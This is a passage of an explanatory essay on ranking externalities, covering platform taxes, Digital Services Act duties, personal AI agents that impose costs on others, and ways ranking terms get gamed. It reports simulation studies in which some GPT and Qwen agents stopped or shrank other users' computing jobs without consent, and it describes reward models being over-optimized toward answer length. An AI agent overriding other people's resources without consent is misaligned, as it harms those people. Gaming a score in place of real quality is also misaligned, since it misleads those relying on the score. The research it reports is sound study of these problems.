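Germano and colleagues conclude that a higher tax leads the platform to choose a lower $\eta$, which reduces misinformation and polarization. In the model as written, however, the tax changes $\eta$ only when $\tau$ crosses 1. Every reader clicks exactly once, so the platform can't change the number of clicks, and it keeps $1-\tau$ for each highlight. It therefore chooses the highest possible $\eta$ if $\tau$ is below 1 and zero if $\tau$ is above 1. The response would be gradual only if a high $\eta$ also reduced the platform's profit in some other way.

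A small invented example with 300 readers adds such a loss. Half of the items are moderate, 1 unit from the truth, and half are extreme, 4 units away. A reader who clicks on an item has a 10 percent chance of highlighting it if it is moderate and a 40 percent chance if it is extreme. We assume that extreme items put some readers off, so the platform loses future visits worth 4 clicks when $\eta$ is 5, and 10 clicks when $\eta$ is very large.

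| Weight $\eta$ | Clicks on moderate, extreme items | Highlights | Average distance from truth | Profit, no tax | Profit, tax of 0.6 | Profit, tax of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150, 150 | 75 | 2.5 | 375 | 330.0 | **315.0** |
| 5 | 100, 200 | 90 | 3.0 | 386 | **332.0** | 314.0 |
| Very large | 60, 240 | 102 | 3.4 | **392** | 330.8 | 310.4 |

Without a tax, the platform gives highlights a very large weight. A tax of 0.6 lowers the weight to 5, and a tax of 0.8 lowers it to zero. If everyone clicks on items from their own side, the polarization measure equals the average distance from the truth, so it falls too.

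The right tax depends on the harm. If each click on an extreme item does harm worth 0.2 clicks, profit before tax minus harm is highest at a weight of 5 (346, against 345 at zero and 344 at the highest weight). If the harm is worth 0.3 clicks, the best weight is zero. Germano and colleagues like the tax because a government can collect it without measuring the misinformation on a platform. The government still needs an estimate of the harm to set the rate.

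### When likes and shares help

The result depends on who likes and shares content. Germano and colleagues cite data on more than 10 million American Facebook users, in which people with extreme views accounted for a disproportionate share of the political news that users passed on. The data showed no such pattern for sports, entertainment or travel.

If everyone is equally likely to highlight, a higher weight has the opposite effect. Most readers are close to the truth, so their highlights push accurate items up. With the two chances in the example swapped, a weight of 5 lowers the average distance from 2.5 to 2.0, so a tax large enough to make the platform drop the weight would leave people worse informed.

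Germano and colleagues therefore suggest taxing only some topics, such as politics and health, or charging more for the kinds of engagement that extreme users favor. This seems sensible, but taxing by topic requires sorting posts by topic, which Facebook's classifier for civic posts did poorly in many countries. The platform might also respond to the tax by personalizing feeds more, which in the model increases polarization but has little effect on misinformation.

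The model measures harm by distance from the truth, so an accurate but cruel post, such as the one mocking the baker, would count as harmless.

Nobody has tried the tax, so the article's evidence concerns the ranking weight. After Facebook switched to meaningful social interactions in 2018, surveys in Italy and the United States found that people who relied on the internet for political information, and on Facebook in particular, became more likely to report extreme positions than other people. They also became more hostile toward the other side. But people choose where they get their news, and Italy held a general election that March, so other influences could have affected the two groups differently.

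Germano and colleagues suggest that the experiment without reshares, which found no effect on polarization, may have been too short and changed too few feeds to detect one. Their explanation is reasonable, but a slow effect that reaches everyone is also the hardest kind to separate from other political influences.

### Taxes on advertising and users

Other economists have proposed taxing what platforms earn. *To Curb Online Harm to Children, Tax Amplification* (Popa-Wyatt, 2026) describes Paul Romer's proposal for a progressive tax on digital advertising revenue, which would push platforms toward subscriptions and away from holding people's attention. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson have argued for a similar tax.

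Maryland passed the first such tax in the United States in 2021, mainly to raise money. Lawmakers wanted the money for school reform, according to *Maryland Fight for Digital Ad Tax is Not Over—Yet* (Bramwell, 2026). The tax is 2.5 to 10 percent of a company's digital advertising revenue in the state. The rate rises with the company's global revenue, and companies with less than $100 million in global revenue pay nothing. By July 2026 Maryland had collected about $535.5 million, but MSLaw reports that the state had spent none of it because of the lawsuits.

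Courts have ruled against Maryland in several of those lawsuits. In August 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a clause that stopped companies from showing the tax as a separate charge on customers' bills. Three decisions on August 14, 2026, went against the tax itself: the Maryland Tax Court's *Peacock TV, LLC v. Comptroller of Maryland* (2026) and two others concerning Google and Apple. Federal law forbids states from taxing online commerce if they don't tax similar offline commerce, and Maryland has no statewide tax on newspaper or billboard advertisements.

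According to PwC's *Maryland Tax Court finds digital advertising tax invalid in three refund cases* (2026), the court also found that the tax violated due process and the constitutional limits on taxing interstate commerce. In one decision, it found that the exemption for broadcasters and news media violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Tax Court is an administrative agency, and Maryland appealed in September, according to MediaPost's *Maryland Seeks To Reinstate Digital Ad Tax* (2026). A state could avoid the first problem by taxing all advertising, but the tax would then have even less to do with feeds.

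Chicago taxes social media companies on their number of users instead of their revenue. Since January 2026 it has charged them 50 cents a month for each active user in the city after the first 100,000, according to WTTW News' *Tech Group Sues Chicago Over First in the Nation Social Media Tax*. The city justifies the tax by citing research that links social media to poor mental health. It expected the tax to raise about $31 million a year for mental health services and related programs. Early collections were reportedly higher, according to Rock Fusco & Connelly's *Chicago’s New Social Media Tax Faces Legal Challenge*.

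NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, sued in March. Beecher Local's *Social media platforms challenge Chicago tax; Pritzker confident in statewide plan* (2026) reported in June that the case was at an early stage and that the city had not yet included the money in its budget. The court seems not to have ruled since.

From January 2027, Illinois will charge platforms a monthly fee based on their number of users and a 10 percent tax on targeted advertising, according to EisnerAmper (2026). NetChoice has sued to block both, as WTTW News' *Tech Group Sues Illinois Over Social Media, Digital Ad Taxes* (2026) reports. Utah and Washington have also passed laws resembling Maryland's, and those laws face legal challenges too, according to TaxProf Blog's *Maryland Digital Ad Tax Rulings Shift Debate to What Comes Next* (2026).

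### Why these taxes barely affect the ranking

Suppose one change to a ranker would earn $1 million by spreading insults, and another would earn $900,000 by spreading recipes. A 10 percent tax on revenue leaves the platform with $900,000 from the insults and $810,000 from the recipes. If it can make only one change, it still chooses the insults. The tax discourages only changes that were barely profitable, whether or not they were harmful.

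A per-user tax depends even less on what users see. Chicago charges a platform the same 50 cents for Maya whether her feed shows her neighbor's bicycle or the mockery of the baker, and the platform owes less if abuse drives her away.

Romer's argument about subscriptions is stronger. A high enough tax could lead platforms to switch to subscriptions, which would give them less reason to keep people scrolling. But subscribers pay for what they enjoy themselves, so someone who enjoys seeing the baker mocked could still be shown plenty of posts that do it.

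These taxes do have practical advantages. Companies already record their revenue and count their users, so they have little room to dispute the amount owed. The money can also pay for treatment or schools even if no feed changes. Chicago's tax makes more sense as a way to fund services for people who may have been harmed than as a way to prevent the harm.

### Taxing the amplification of harm

Popa-Wyatt, a philosopher at the University of Manchester, argues that a tax should depend on the harm itself. She proposes it in response to bans on social media for children. Three months after Australia's ban began in December 2025, 85 percent of under-16s were still using the restricted platforms, and they were shifting some of their attention to less regulated services such as messaging apps and AI companions. A ban also leaves the ranker unchanged for everyone who remains.

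Her Digital Harm Levy would rise and fall with a platform's "Harmful Content Exposure Rate", the share of post impressions that fall into harm categories set by an independent regulator. A platform could reduce its bill by demoting harmful posts or slowing their spread, without removing anything. She compares the levy to Britain's tax on sugary drinks, which led manufacturers to change their recipes.

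This gives platforms a much better incentive than a tax on revenue. If a platform pays $t$ each time it shows a harmful post, and showing a post earns it $V$, the most profitable ranking score is

$$S = V - t \cdot P(\text{harmful})$$

This is a spillover term, although the platform adopts it only to save money. A post that would earn 2 cents but has an expected charge of 3 cents ranks below a harmless post that would earn half a cent.

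Measuring the rate is easier than predicting the harm of each post. An auditor could take a random sample of 100,000 showings and have people label them. If 200 were harmful, the margin of error would be about 14 percent of the estimate, which is precise enough for a tax bill. The platform would still need a prediction for every post, but it could use everything it knows about the post and its viewers.

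Setting the levy requires the same estimates as a spillover term. A laboratory can measure the sugar in a bottle, but someone has to decide how much worse a threat is than a crude joke, and how much the baker loses when one more person sees the mockery. The experiments that hid toxic posts could not establish whether even the viewers themselves were better off. If the charge is too high, platforms will demote many harmless posts to be safe.

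The details of the rate matter too:

- **Dilution.** A platform that doubles its harmless showings halves the rate without preventing any harm. Charging for each harmful showing would avoid this.
- **Children.** A post about extreme dieting may be much more dangerous for a 13-year-old than for most adults. To charge more for showing it to children, the regulator needs to know who they are, which is also what makes bans difficult to enforce.
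- **Benefits.** The levy gives no credit for a comment that encourages a new author. If posts by ordinary people are harder to classify than those by professionals, a platform could save money by showing fewer of them.

In the United States, the levy would also raise a harder free-speech question than Maryland's tax does. Maryland lost in court partly because its tax exempted news media. A tax that depends on which lawful posts a platform shows comes much closer to taxing opinions. Popa-Wyatt proposes to build her levy into Britain's existing tax on digital services.

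### Risk assessments under the Digital Services Act

The European Union has mostly relied on regulation instead of taxes. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including those from their recommender systems, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. Independent auditors check their compliance, and fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide annual revenue. The law also gives regulators and vetted researchers access to platforms' data.

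Popa-Wyatt objects that such rules leave the profit motive unchanged, because a platform that fully complies can still make the same money from amplification that stays within the law. This is true of a platform that has done enough to satisfy the regulator, since it gains nothing by doing more. If it were charged for each harmful showing, it would save money with every one it prevented.

The objection is too strong as a criticism of the law, since the threat of a fine is also a financial incentive. Duties can address risks that are hard to price, such as people using a platform to organize attacks on refugees. A regulator would not want a platform to decide that the attacks were worth the charge. Duties can also produce evidence. Facebook gave up a stronger demotion of posts that were "bad for the world" because people opened the app less often in tests. A regulator with access to the results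 could ask why the weaker version was a reasonable response to the risk.

The weakness is that "reasonable" is open to interpretation. A platform writes the first account of its own risks, and two honest auditors could disagree about how many lost visits it should accept to prevent a given amount of harm. A tax sets a specific number for that tradeoff, though that number may be wrong.

### Comparing outside pressure with a term in the ranker

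| Route | Who estimates the effects | What the platform gains by reducing harm | Who decides how much harm counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term in the ranker | The platform | Whatever helps its business or reputation | The platform |
| Tax on revenue or users | Nobody needs to | Almost nothing | Nobody |
| Tax on measured harm | A regulator overall, the platform for each post | A lower bill | Lawmakers and the regulator |
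| Risk-assessment duties | The platform, with outside checks | A lower risk of fines | The platform, within limits set by regulators |

The best argument for counting these effects in the ranker, rather than taxing them, is that the platform knows far more than any tax office. It can see that Maya's neighbor has posted once, got no response and may not try again. It can promote posts that benefit other people as well as demote those that harm them, and correct a mistake the next day. But it has little reason to count people whose suffering doesn't reduce its profits, such as the baker if he has no account. It can also drop the term without telling anyone, as LinkedIn may already have done.

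A tax on measured harm gives the platform a reason to count effects on the baker. If the charge for showing harmful content had exceeded the value of the visits Facebook lost, the stronger demotion would have been more profitable. A tax on revenue would not have changed Facebook's choice.

Elected lawmakers also have a better claim than a company to decide how much harm should count, because voters can remove them and courts can review what they do. But a government that decides which lawful posts are harmful could add criticism of itself to the list, so the categories would need protection from whoever is in power. A harm tax that works also brings in less each year, and a city government that relies on it to run clinics may not want the harm to fall too far.

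Users can move to a rival under any of these arrangements, and the 2022 experiment that hid toxic posts found a small shift of this kind. A platform that adopts a costly spillover term alone risks losing users to competitors, while a tax or a legal duty applies to all large platforms at once, which is one of the best reasons for outside intervention. Foreign platforms may still escape, and so may small ones, since Maryland and Chicago both exempt companies below a certain size.

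Whether the tax still helps depends on what the rivals show. Suppose people spend 100 hours on a platform and see 5 harmful posts an hour, or 500 in all. A tax cuts the rate to 3 an hour, but some users move to an untaxed rival that shows 10 an hour. If 20 of the 100 hours move, people see 440 harmful posts, fewer than before the tax. If 30 hours move, they see 510, slightly more than before. A regulator should therefore measure harm across the whole market, including untaxed platforms.

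### How the routes can work together

A tax can work well with a term inside the ranker because the two need different information. The regulator decides how much to charge for a harmful showing and checks the total from a sample. The platform works out which posts to move. Data access of the kind the Digital Services Act provides would let outsiders check the sample and the platform's claims about it.

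A tax and the platform's own ranking penalty can also count the same harm twice. Suppose showing a post does expected harm worth 6 units, and the platform already subtracts 6 from the post's score. If a tax adds an expected charge of 6, a ranker that includes the tax as another cost will subtract 12. It would then hide posts that do more good than harm. The platform should remove its own penalty for any harm that the tax fully covers, and keep its terms for effects the tax leaves out, such as encouragement to new authors.

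Before taxing platforms, a government could require them to publish the rate at which they show harmful posts for a year or two, broken down by category and audited from random samples. If auditors could not agree on which posts belonged in a category, that category would not be ready for a tax. Auditors might agree on what counts as a threat or fraud long before they agree on what counts as "divisive" politics.

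## Personal AI agents and the people they affect

Ranking terms and taxes apply to companies that control feeds, but people also use AI agents, which carry out tasks for one person, such as booking a table, bidding in an auction or negotiating a price. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that each have their own computer and pursue a user's goals across the apps the user has connected. Such an agent can take the last appointment, flood a small business with questions or outbid someone who needs the item more. These effects are spillovers, like the harm to the baker when a ranker shows Maya a post she enjoys.

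### Ten helpful agents and one repair shop

Suppose Maya's neighbor now repairs bicycles for a living. Ten customers will collect their bicycles this evening, once he has finished all of them. Each customer has an agent that can message him all day about his progress, so that its user arrives at the right time and saves 30 minutes of waiting. Answering one agent takes him 5 minutes, which delays each of the ten customers by 5 minutes.

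| Agents that keep asking | Minutes gained by each of their users | Minutes gained by each other customer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +25 | −5 |
| 5 | +5 | −25 |
| 10 | −20 | – |

An agent that keeps asking saves its user 25 minutes compared with keeping quiet, whatever the other agents do. But when all ten agents keep asking, every user is 20 minutes worse off than if all ten had kept quiet.

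A Pigouvian charge would equal the 45 minutes that each agent takes from the nine other customers. That exceeds the 25 minutes its own user gains, so the agents would stop asking and no one would gain or lose any time. A single agent acting for all ten customers would do better, because it could ask and share the answers, leaving each customer 25 minutes ahead.

### One agent per user or one for everyone

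In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared giving each user a separate agent, which could message the other agents, with having one agent serve everybody. They simulated four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing the machines that test code before a release, patients sharing a clinic's calendar, and groups of people sharing a food order or a booking. The users wanted different things, and there was not enough for all of them. In one scenario, the researchers' jobs needed 288 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), but the budget was 100 million.

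The table gives results for two of the five models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in percent:

| Setting and measure | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Code release: value of merged changes, compared with the best possible | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
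| Clinic: urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 70.5 | 84.3 | 65.3 | 74.2 |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honored the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

Rival interests seem to explain only part of these gaps. In the computing setting, many agents never did anything, which didn't help their own users either. With 4 users, 66 percent of Sonnet 5's agents took some action, but with 16 users only 10 percent did. Adding a lead agent told to maximize total value raised the Claude teams above the single agent when there were 4 or 8 users, so part of the problem was probably that no agent was setting priorities.

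In the group orders, agents often checked out before a message containing the request had reached them. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed orders. Agents using Opus 5 honored the request in 46 percent of plain reruns, and blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73 percent.

In the clinic, the Claude agents often offered urgent patients a waitlist or a later day instead of displacing a routine appointment. Instructions to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call raised Opus 5's separate agents to 95.3 percent, well above the single agent, which had not received them.

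Agents can also interfere with each other on a joint task. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone.

In the computing setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5's agents never did. Another AI model judged consent, and the researchers did not check its judgments against people's. Runs with such interference usually had a higher total score. The total can therefore hide a loss to the person whose job an agent stopped, just as total engagement hid Ingrid's loss when the platform chose arguments for her and Dev.

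### Similar models on the same road

One way to tell the causes apart is to ask whether a user would gain if only that user's agent behaved differently. If so, the agent is serving its own user poorly. In the bicycle example, the user would not gain, so the loss comes from rival interests.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, found a large loss of this second sort. They had 50 agents, all running the same small GPT model, choose between two identical roads for 60 rounds. If $n$ of the $N$ drivers used a road, the trip took

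$$20 + 80\,\frac{n}{N}$$

minutes, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. When a daily tip named the road that had been emptier the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers would probably see the tip and switch to that road. The average rose to 95 minutes, because about 96 percent of the agents used the same road and avoided a rush that never came. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road took 95 minutes and could have cut this to 26 by switching alone.

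Six groups of 20 people who got the same tip and warning averaged about 62 minutes. Some people usually followed the tip and others usually did the opposite, which may have kept the roads balanced, whereas nearly all the agents went against the tip.

Another 240 people shared the roads with agents, in 24 groups of 20. All of them got the tip and the warning.

| Group | People's average trip | Agents' average trip | Group average |
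|---|---|---|---|
| 15 people, 5 agents | 61.3 min | 61.2 min | 61.3 min |
| 10 people, 10 agents | 57.2 min | 66.5 min | 61.9 min |
| 5 people, 15 agents | 43.5 min | 80.2 min | 71.0 min |

People increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. If the agents had been driving for real users, those users would have been worse off, while people who chose for themselves gained.

The size of the effect depends on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. But agents running a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, crowded onto one road at its default settings even without the warning, so better models may not solve the problem. Every prompt also included an instruction to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the agents to outguess each other.

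Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, found a similar loss when 16 agents each had one job to complete on either of two servers. One server broke down and recovered, but a delayed status report still listed it as unavailable. The researchers then showed the agents a record of a successful request there. In the last round, nine jobs remained, with room for six on the recovered server and two on the other. If $m$ agents choose the recovered server and $b$ choose the other, the number of jobs completed is

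$$\min(m,6) + \min(b,2)$$

Nine agents choosing between two servers could complete eight jobs if seven went to the recovered server and two to the other. In each of 24 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine chose the recovered server and completed six jobs. Each agent had a two-in-three chance of success, but any one of them could have guaranteed its own success by going to the other server. All five models tested left some capacity unused.

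The researchers gave each agent a number without saying what to do with it. With two of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups completed more jobs when each agent had a different number than when all had the same one. The different numbers led the agents to spread out, even though each agent's only goal was to do its own job.

Mixing different models is a less certain remedy. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven small, old language models repeatedly decide whether to use a resource with room for one to six of them. A varied group that learned from experience overloaded the resource less often than identical simple agents did when there was room for well over half the group, but more often when there was room for less than half.

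The comparison favors the simple agents because Johnson weighted their coin tosses to match the capacity, which real agents may not know. Johnson also reports that when there was room for only one agent, some agents won 84 percent of rounds, even though the resource overloaded in about 92 percent of rounds. But an agent also won by staying out during an overload, which must account for at least about nine in ten of those wins. The wins are therefore not evidence that these agents got the resource at everyone else's expense.

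### Many providers, each with its own users

A company that ranks a feed chooses among all the posts and can add a term to every score for effects on other users. But personal AI agents come from many providers, and each provider has a reason to count only the effects on its own users.

Suppose one provider serves five of the ten bicycle customers. Each agent that keeps asking saves its user 30 minutes and takes a total of 25 minutes from those five customers, so the provider gains by letting all five ask. It would gain from holding them back only if it served at least seven of the ten. Even then, its users might switch to a rival whose agents keep asking. No provider counts the effect on the neighbor, who has no agent and spends 50 minutes of his day answering messages.

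Agents have an advantage over rankers because they can talk to each other. If two providers each sent one agent to ask on behalf of five customers, everyone would be 20 minutes ahead. But for more complicated tasks, the agents would have to share what their users want, which may be private. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu et al., 2026) lists private information and conflicting goals among the difficulties for an agent that serves several people. A single agent for a whole clinic is a useful benchmark, but it would handle every patient's medical details, and many people would not want to share an agent with strangers.

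### Limits and prices set by the venue

Whoever runs the shop, road or booking system can see every agent's requests, whichever provider the agent comes from. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu et al., 2026) suggests allocation caps or priority queues if the agents of well-resourced users keep taking scarce appointments. Maya's neighbor could answer each customer once a day, or post his progress on a page that every agent can read. A cap should apply per customer rather than per agent, because otherwise someone could get around it by running ten agents.

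He could also charge for messages. A fee matched to the harm a message does to other customers would work like the tax on measured harm, and a customer with an urgent reason could still pay it. Agents can handle many tiny prices that would annoy a person. But rich customers can pay a fee more easily, so it gives them more weight, and a fair price still depends on how much one person's time should count against another's.

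Prices work best when interests conflict. The agents on the crowded road passed up a saving of 69 minutes, so they might ignore a toll too. A road operator could instead vary the information it gives them. In groups of 20 agents, the average trip took 95 minutes when all got the tip and warning, and 71 minutes when all got only the previous day's travel times. When 5 got the tip and warning and the other 15 got the travel times, the average was 65 minutes.

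### Developers' rules and loyalty to the user

Developers also publish rules for how their models should treat other people. OpenAI revised its rules, the Model Spec, in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI now asks models to account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions and attend to the circumstances of the people affected. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, especially as their actions become more consequential.

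Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that users can now override the duty to control and communicate side effects, which used to be at the level that only OpenAI can set. Mowshowitz regrets the change but passes on an AI model's view that it makes no practical difference. The Spec also describes a goal, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's caveat that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

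Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, emphasizes character more than rules, as Mowshowitz notes. It asks Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other side in a negotiation, but not to represent that side's interests. This should stop an agent from lying to the neighbor to get a bicycle sooner. It is less clear whether it would stop the agent from asking him for updates all day.

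Rules like these are better at preventing one serious harm than many small ones. The earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already aimed to prevent "serious harm to users or others", but a five-minute delay is not serious. Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues more generally that AI systems that each behave as intended can still be harmful as a group.

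Some people will object that an agent should be loyal to its user, who relies on it and usually cannot check what it gave up for someone else's benefit. A provider that decides when its agents yield to other people could also favor its business partners. Paliskara and colleagues acknowledge that disregarding a user's preference can itself count as misalignment, but they also suggest training agents to consider the welfare of other agents' users. When two users want the same appointment, an agent cannot fully respect both its own user's preference and the other user's welfare.

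This is a good objection to secret sacrifices. It is much weaker against open limits, since a lawyer can be loyal to a client and still refuse to lie in court. It doesn't apply to the road and server experiments, where the agents were failing their own users.

The new Model Spec tries to respect loyalty by having the model point out consequences the user may have overlooked and then leave the decision to the user. This helps when the user would care about those consequences. In the bicycle example, though, a customer who knows about the delays and cares only about their own wait will still tell the agent to keep asking. The neighbor's limit of one answer a day works even for that customer, and because it applies equally to every agent, nobody is disadvantaged by having a more considerate one.

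## How a term for effects on others can be gamed or misspecified

A ranking term that gives posts points for their effects on other people can be gamed, because authors and users can change their behavior to collect the points. The term can also fail when nobody tries to game it, because the platform never observes these effects and instead ranks by a stand-in such as predicted comments.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimizing a stand-in weakens its link to the goal. They call these regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

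### Noisy estimates and extreme scores

The regressional type comes from picking the highest of many noisy estimates. Suppose the estimated effect of a post on other people is its true effect plus a random error, $\hat{s} = s + \varepsilon$. True effects have variance 1 and errors have variance 3. Both follow a normal distribution around zero and are unrelated to each other. The best guess of the true effect is then

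$$E[s \mid \hat{s}] = \frac{1}{1+3}\,\hat{s}$$

so a post estimated at 4 is worth 1 on average, and the other 3 units are luck. Unbiased estimates don't prevent this, because the ranker favors posts whose errors happen to be positive. If it takes the highest of 50 such estimates, that estimate averages about 4.5, while the post behind it is worth about 1.1.

The mistake can change what Maya sees. Suppose one post is worth 1.0 to her and has an estimated effect of 4 on others, while another is worth 2.5 to her and has an estimated effect of zero. Taken at face value, the totals are 5.0 and 2.5. After the correction they are 2.0 and 2.5, so the second post should come first. Statisticians call this correction shrinking. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says the regressional type seems the easiest to beat because this kind of correction is available.

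The extremal type is harder to anticipate. It occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary posts no longer holds at unusual values. In Srinivasan's Reddit experiment, three added comments led people to post more, but six had no effect on average. A ranker that assigned six comments twice the benefit of three would keep sending comments to authors who had stopped benefiting from them.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage depends on how common very large errors are. With the normal errors above, a higher estimate still means a better post on average. If huge errors are much more common, the highest estimates can be almost entirely error, and optimizing the measure further can be useless or even harmful. Suppose a burst of fake reshares gives 5 of 10,000 posts an estimated effect of 100, while no other post exceeds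 10. A ranker that picks the top five will pick those posts, and if they are spam, it will do worse than picking at random.

### Posts that accompany good outcomes

With the causal type, the term learns which posts come before a good outcome, whether or not they produce it. In an invented example, comments have no effect on how often anyone posts, but new parents get many comments on their baby photos and also post often, because they have a new baby.

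| Authors | Number | Number who got a comment | Chance of posting again |
|---|---|---|---|
| New parents | 100 | 80 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 180 | 20% |

Of the 260 authors who got a comment, 84 (32 percent) post again, compared with 156 (21 percent) of the other 740. A model without data on who has a baby will attribute the difference of 11 percentage points to the comments. The ranker will then direct comments to authors, making the feed somewhat worse for viewers, but nobody will post more as a result.

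The same thing can happen when developers train a language model to produce answers that score well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a scoring model learns to reward length. Choosing answers by that score then produces longer answers that are no better.

### Writing for the score

In the adversarial type, people with goals of their own exploit the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and that people bred cobras to collect the reward.

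Authors can also game a bonus for newcomers. Under LinkedIn's 2018 formula, an author who expected five reactions could have multiplied the bonus by about 150 by posting from a new account, if the ranker did not link it to the old one. LinkedIn's later model rewards authors who seem to post only when they get feedback, so an author could gain by pausing after every post that got little feedback.

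Groups can also trade comments. If ten authors agree to comment on one another's posts, each post starts with nine comments. At Facebook's original rates, nine significant comments from strangers were worth 81 points, the same as 81 likes before those likes were adjusted for closeness. AI makes this easier, since one person can now produce varied replies from many accounts. Authors who use engagement bait don't need partners, because a provocative question may draw replies by itself.

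Negative terms are open to a different attack. With the weights in X's August 2026 release, raising the predicted chance of a report by one percentage point lowers a post's score by 2.34 points, more than four times what a like predicted with certainty adds. A group harassing a user might repeatedly report that user's posts and so train the model to predict more reports on them. The term would then penalize the user it should protect, unless X discounts reports from such groups.

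People can fool classifiers by changing a post's wording. Suppose someone replaces a crude joke about the baker with "I feel real compassion for him, and we should all reflect on why nobody should order there." On the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's scale, the good traits might rise from 0.1 to 0.6, while divisive persuasion might fall from 0.3 to 0.2 and toxicity from 0.6 to 0.05. The score would rise from −0.35 to 0.475, though the baker might lose just as many customers. Someone can use a language model to generate hundreds of versions until one scores well.

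It is hard to measure how common such practices are, because the clumsiest ones are the easiest to find. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) identified 734,173 coordinated accounts in a study of Chinese-language activity in the Japanese-language part of X. Their activity was mostly commercial, and only 0.038 percent of their posts made political claims. They may have mentioned one another partly to inflate engagement. One of two surges coincided with a change in X's payout rules, but the study does not establish that payments caused it. X had suspended 96.79 percent of the accounts by the time of the check, so it does catch crude coordination, but that figure does not measure how much subtle coordination it misses.

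*MoltGraph* (2026) studies Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where coordinated posts got about 506 percent more early engagement and 243 percent more exposure than similar posts. Causation may partly run the other way, since a post that many agents like at once can look coordinated. The gap shrank but did not disappear when the researchers left out accounts that help run the site.

### Authors who all chase the same audience

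Authors can also follow a reward honestly and still leave viewers worse off. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems*, studied rewards with two natural properties. A post earns at least as much as one that suits the viewer less, and the total paid to authors never falls when one of them improves. Paying authors by exposure or engagement usually satisfies both.

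Their theorem considers a case where slightly more than half of viewers share one taste and the others each have their own. Every author then serves the majority. If there are many authors and viewers pay attention to $K$ posts, total welfare is at most about $K/(K+1)$ of what it could be. When viewers pay attention only to the top post ($K = 1$), about half of the possible welfare is lost.

Suppose there are 20 viewers and 10 authors. Eleven viewers want comedy, and the other nine each want something different. Each viewer reached is worth 1 point, and authors with equally good posts split the points.

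| What authors make | Points for each comedian | Points for a niche author | Viewers served |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten make comedy | 1.1 | – | 11 |
| Nine make comedy, one serves a niche | 1.2 | 1.0 | 12 |
| One makes comedy, nine serve niches | 11.0 | 1.0 | 20 |

If all ten authors make comedy, none wants to leave, because they would get only 1.0 in a niche. If only one makes comedy, each niche author would get 5.5 by switching to comedy. Authors therefore end up in the first row, although the last row would serve every viewer.

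Yao and colleagues propose making an author's reward for a post depend on the posts ranked below it. When only the top post counts, its author earns the difference between its value to the viewer and that of the next best post. Ten equally good comedy posts then earn nothing, so authors turn to different kinds of posts. With the right settings, the reward equals what viewers would lose if the author's post were missing, much like a Pigouvian bonus.

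They prove that the best outcome is then always stable, though worse stable outcomes may also exist in general. In simulations with 10 authors, using invented viewers and film ratings, these rewards produced more welfare than rewards based on exposure or engagement. With invented viewers, the gain came mainly from people with less common tastes. It was smaller when changing topics was costly for authors.

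The model assumes that the platform knows exactly how well each post suits each viewer, so none of the loss under ordinary rewards comes from estimation error. The proposed reward also creates a new way to abuse the system, because a rival who copies the only comedy post can cut its author's reward from 11 to zero. AI makes such copying very easy.

### Users who boost posts for other people

Some users manipulate a ranker for unselfish reasons, such as helping authors they think it suppresses. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users online for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, and 32 had deliberately interacted with posts, or avoided doing so, to influence other people's feeds.

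The paper models a recommender that keeps only the strongest patterns in people's ratings. Suppose 100 people give a popular book a rating of 1, and four others give a niche book a rating of 1. A pattern's strength is its singular value, which is 10 for the first group and 2 for the second. A recommender that ignores patterns weaker than 2.5 will recommend the popular book to all 104 people. If 20 of the 100 also give the niche book a rating of 0.5, the weaker pattern strengthens to about 2.8, so the recommender keeps it. The four readers now get the book they want, and the other 100 still get their favorite.

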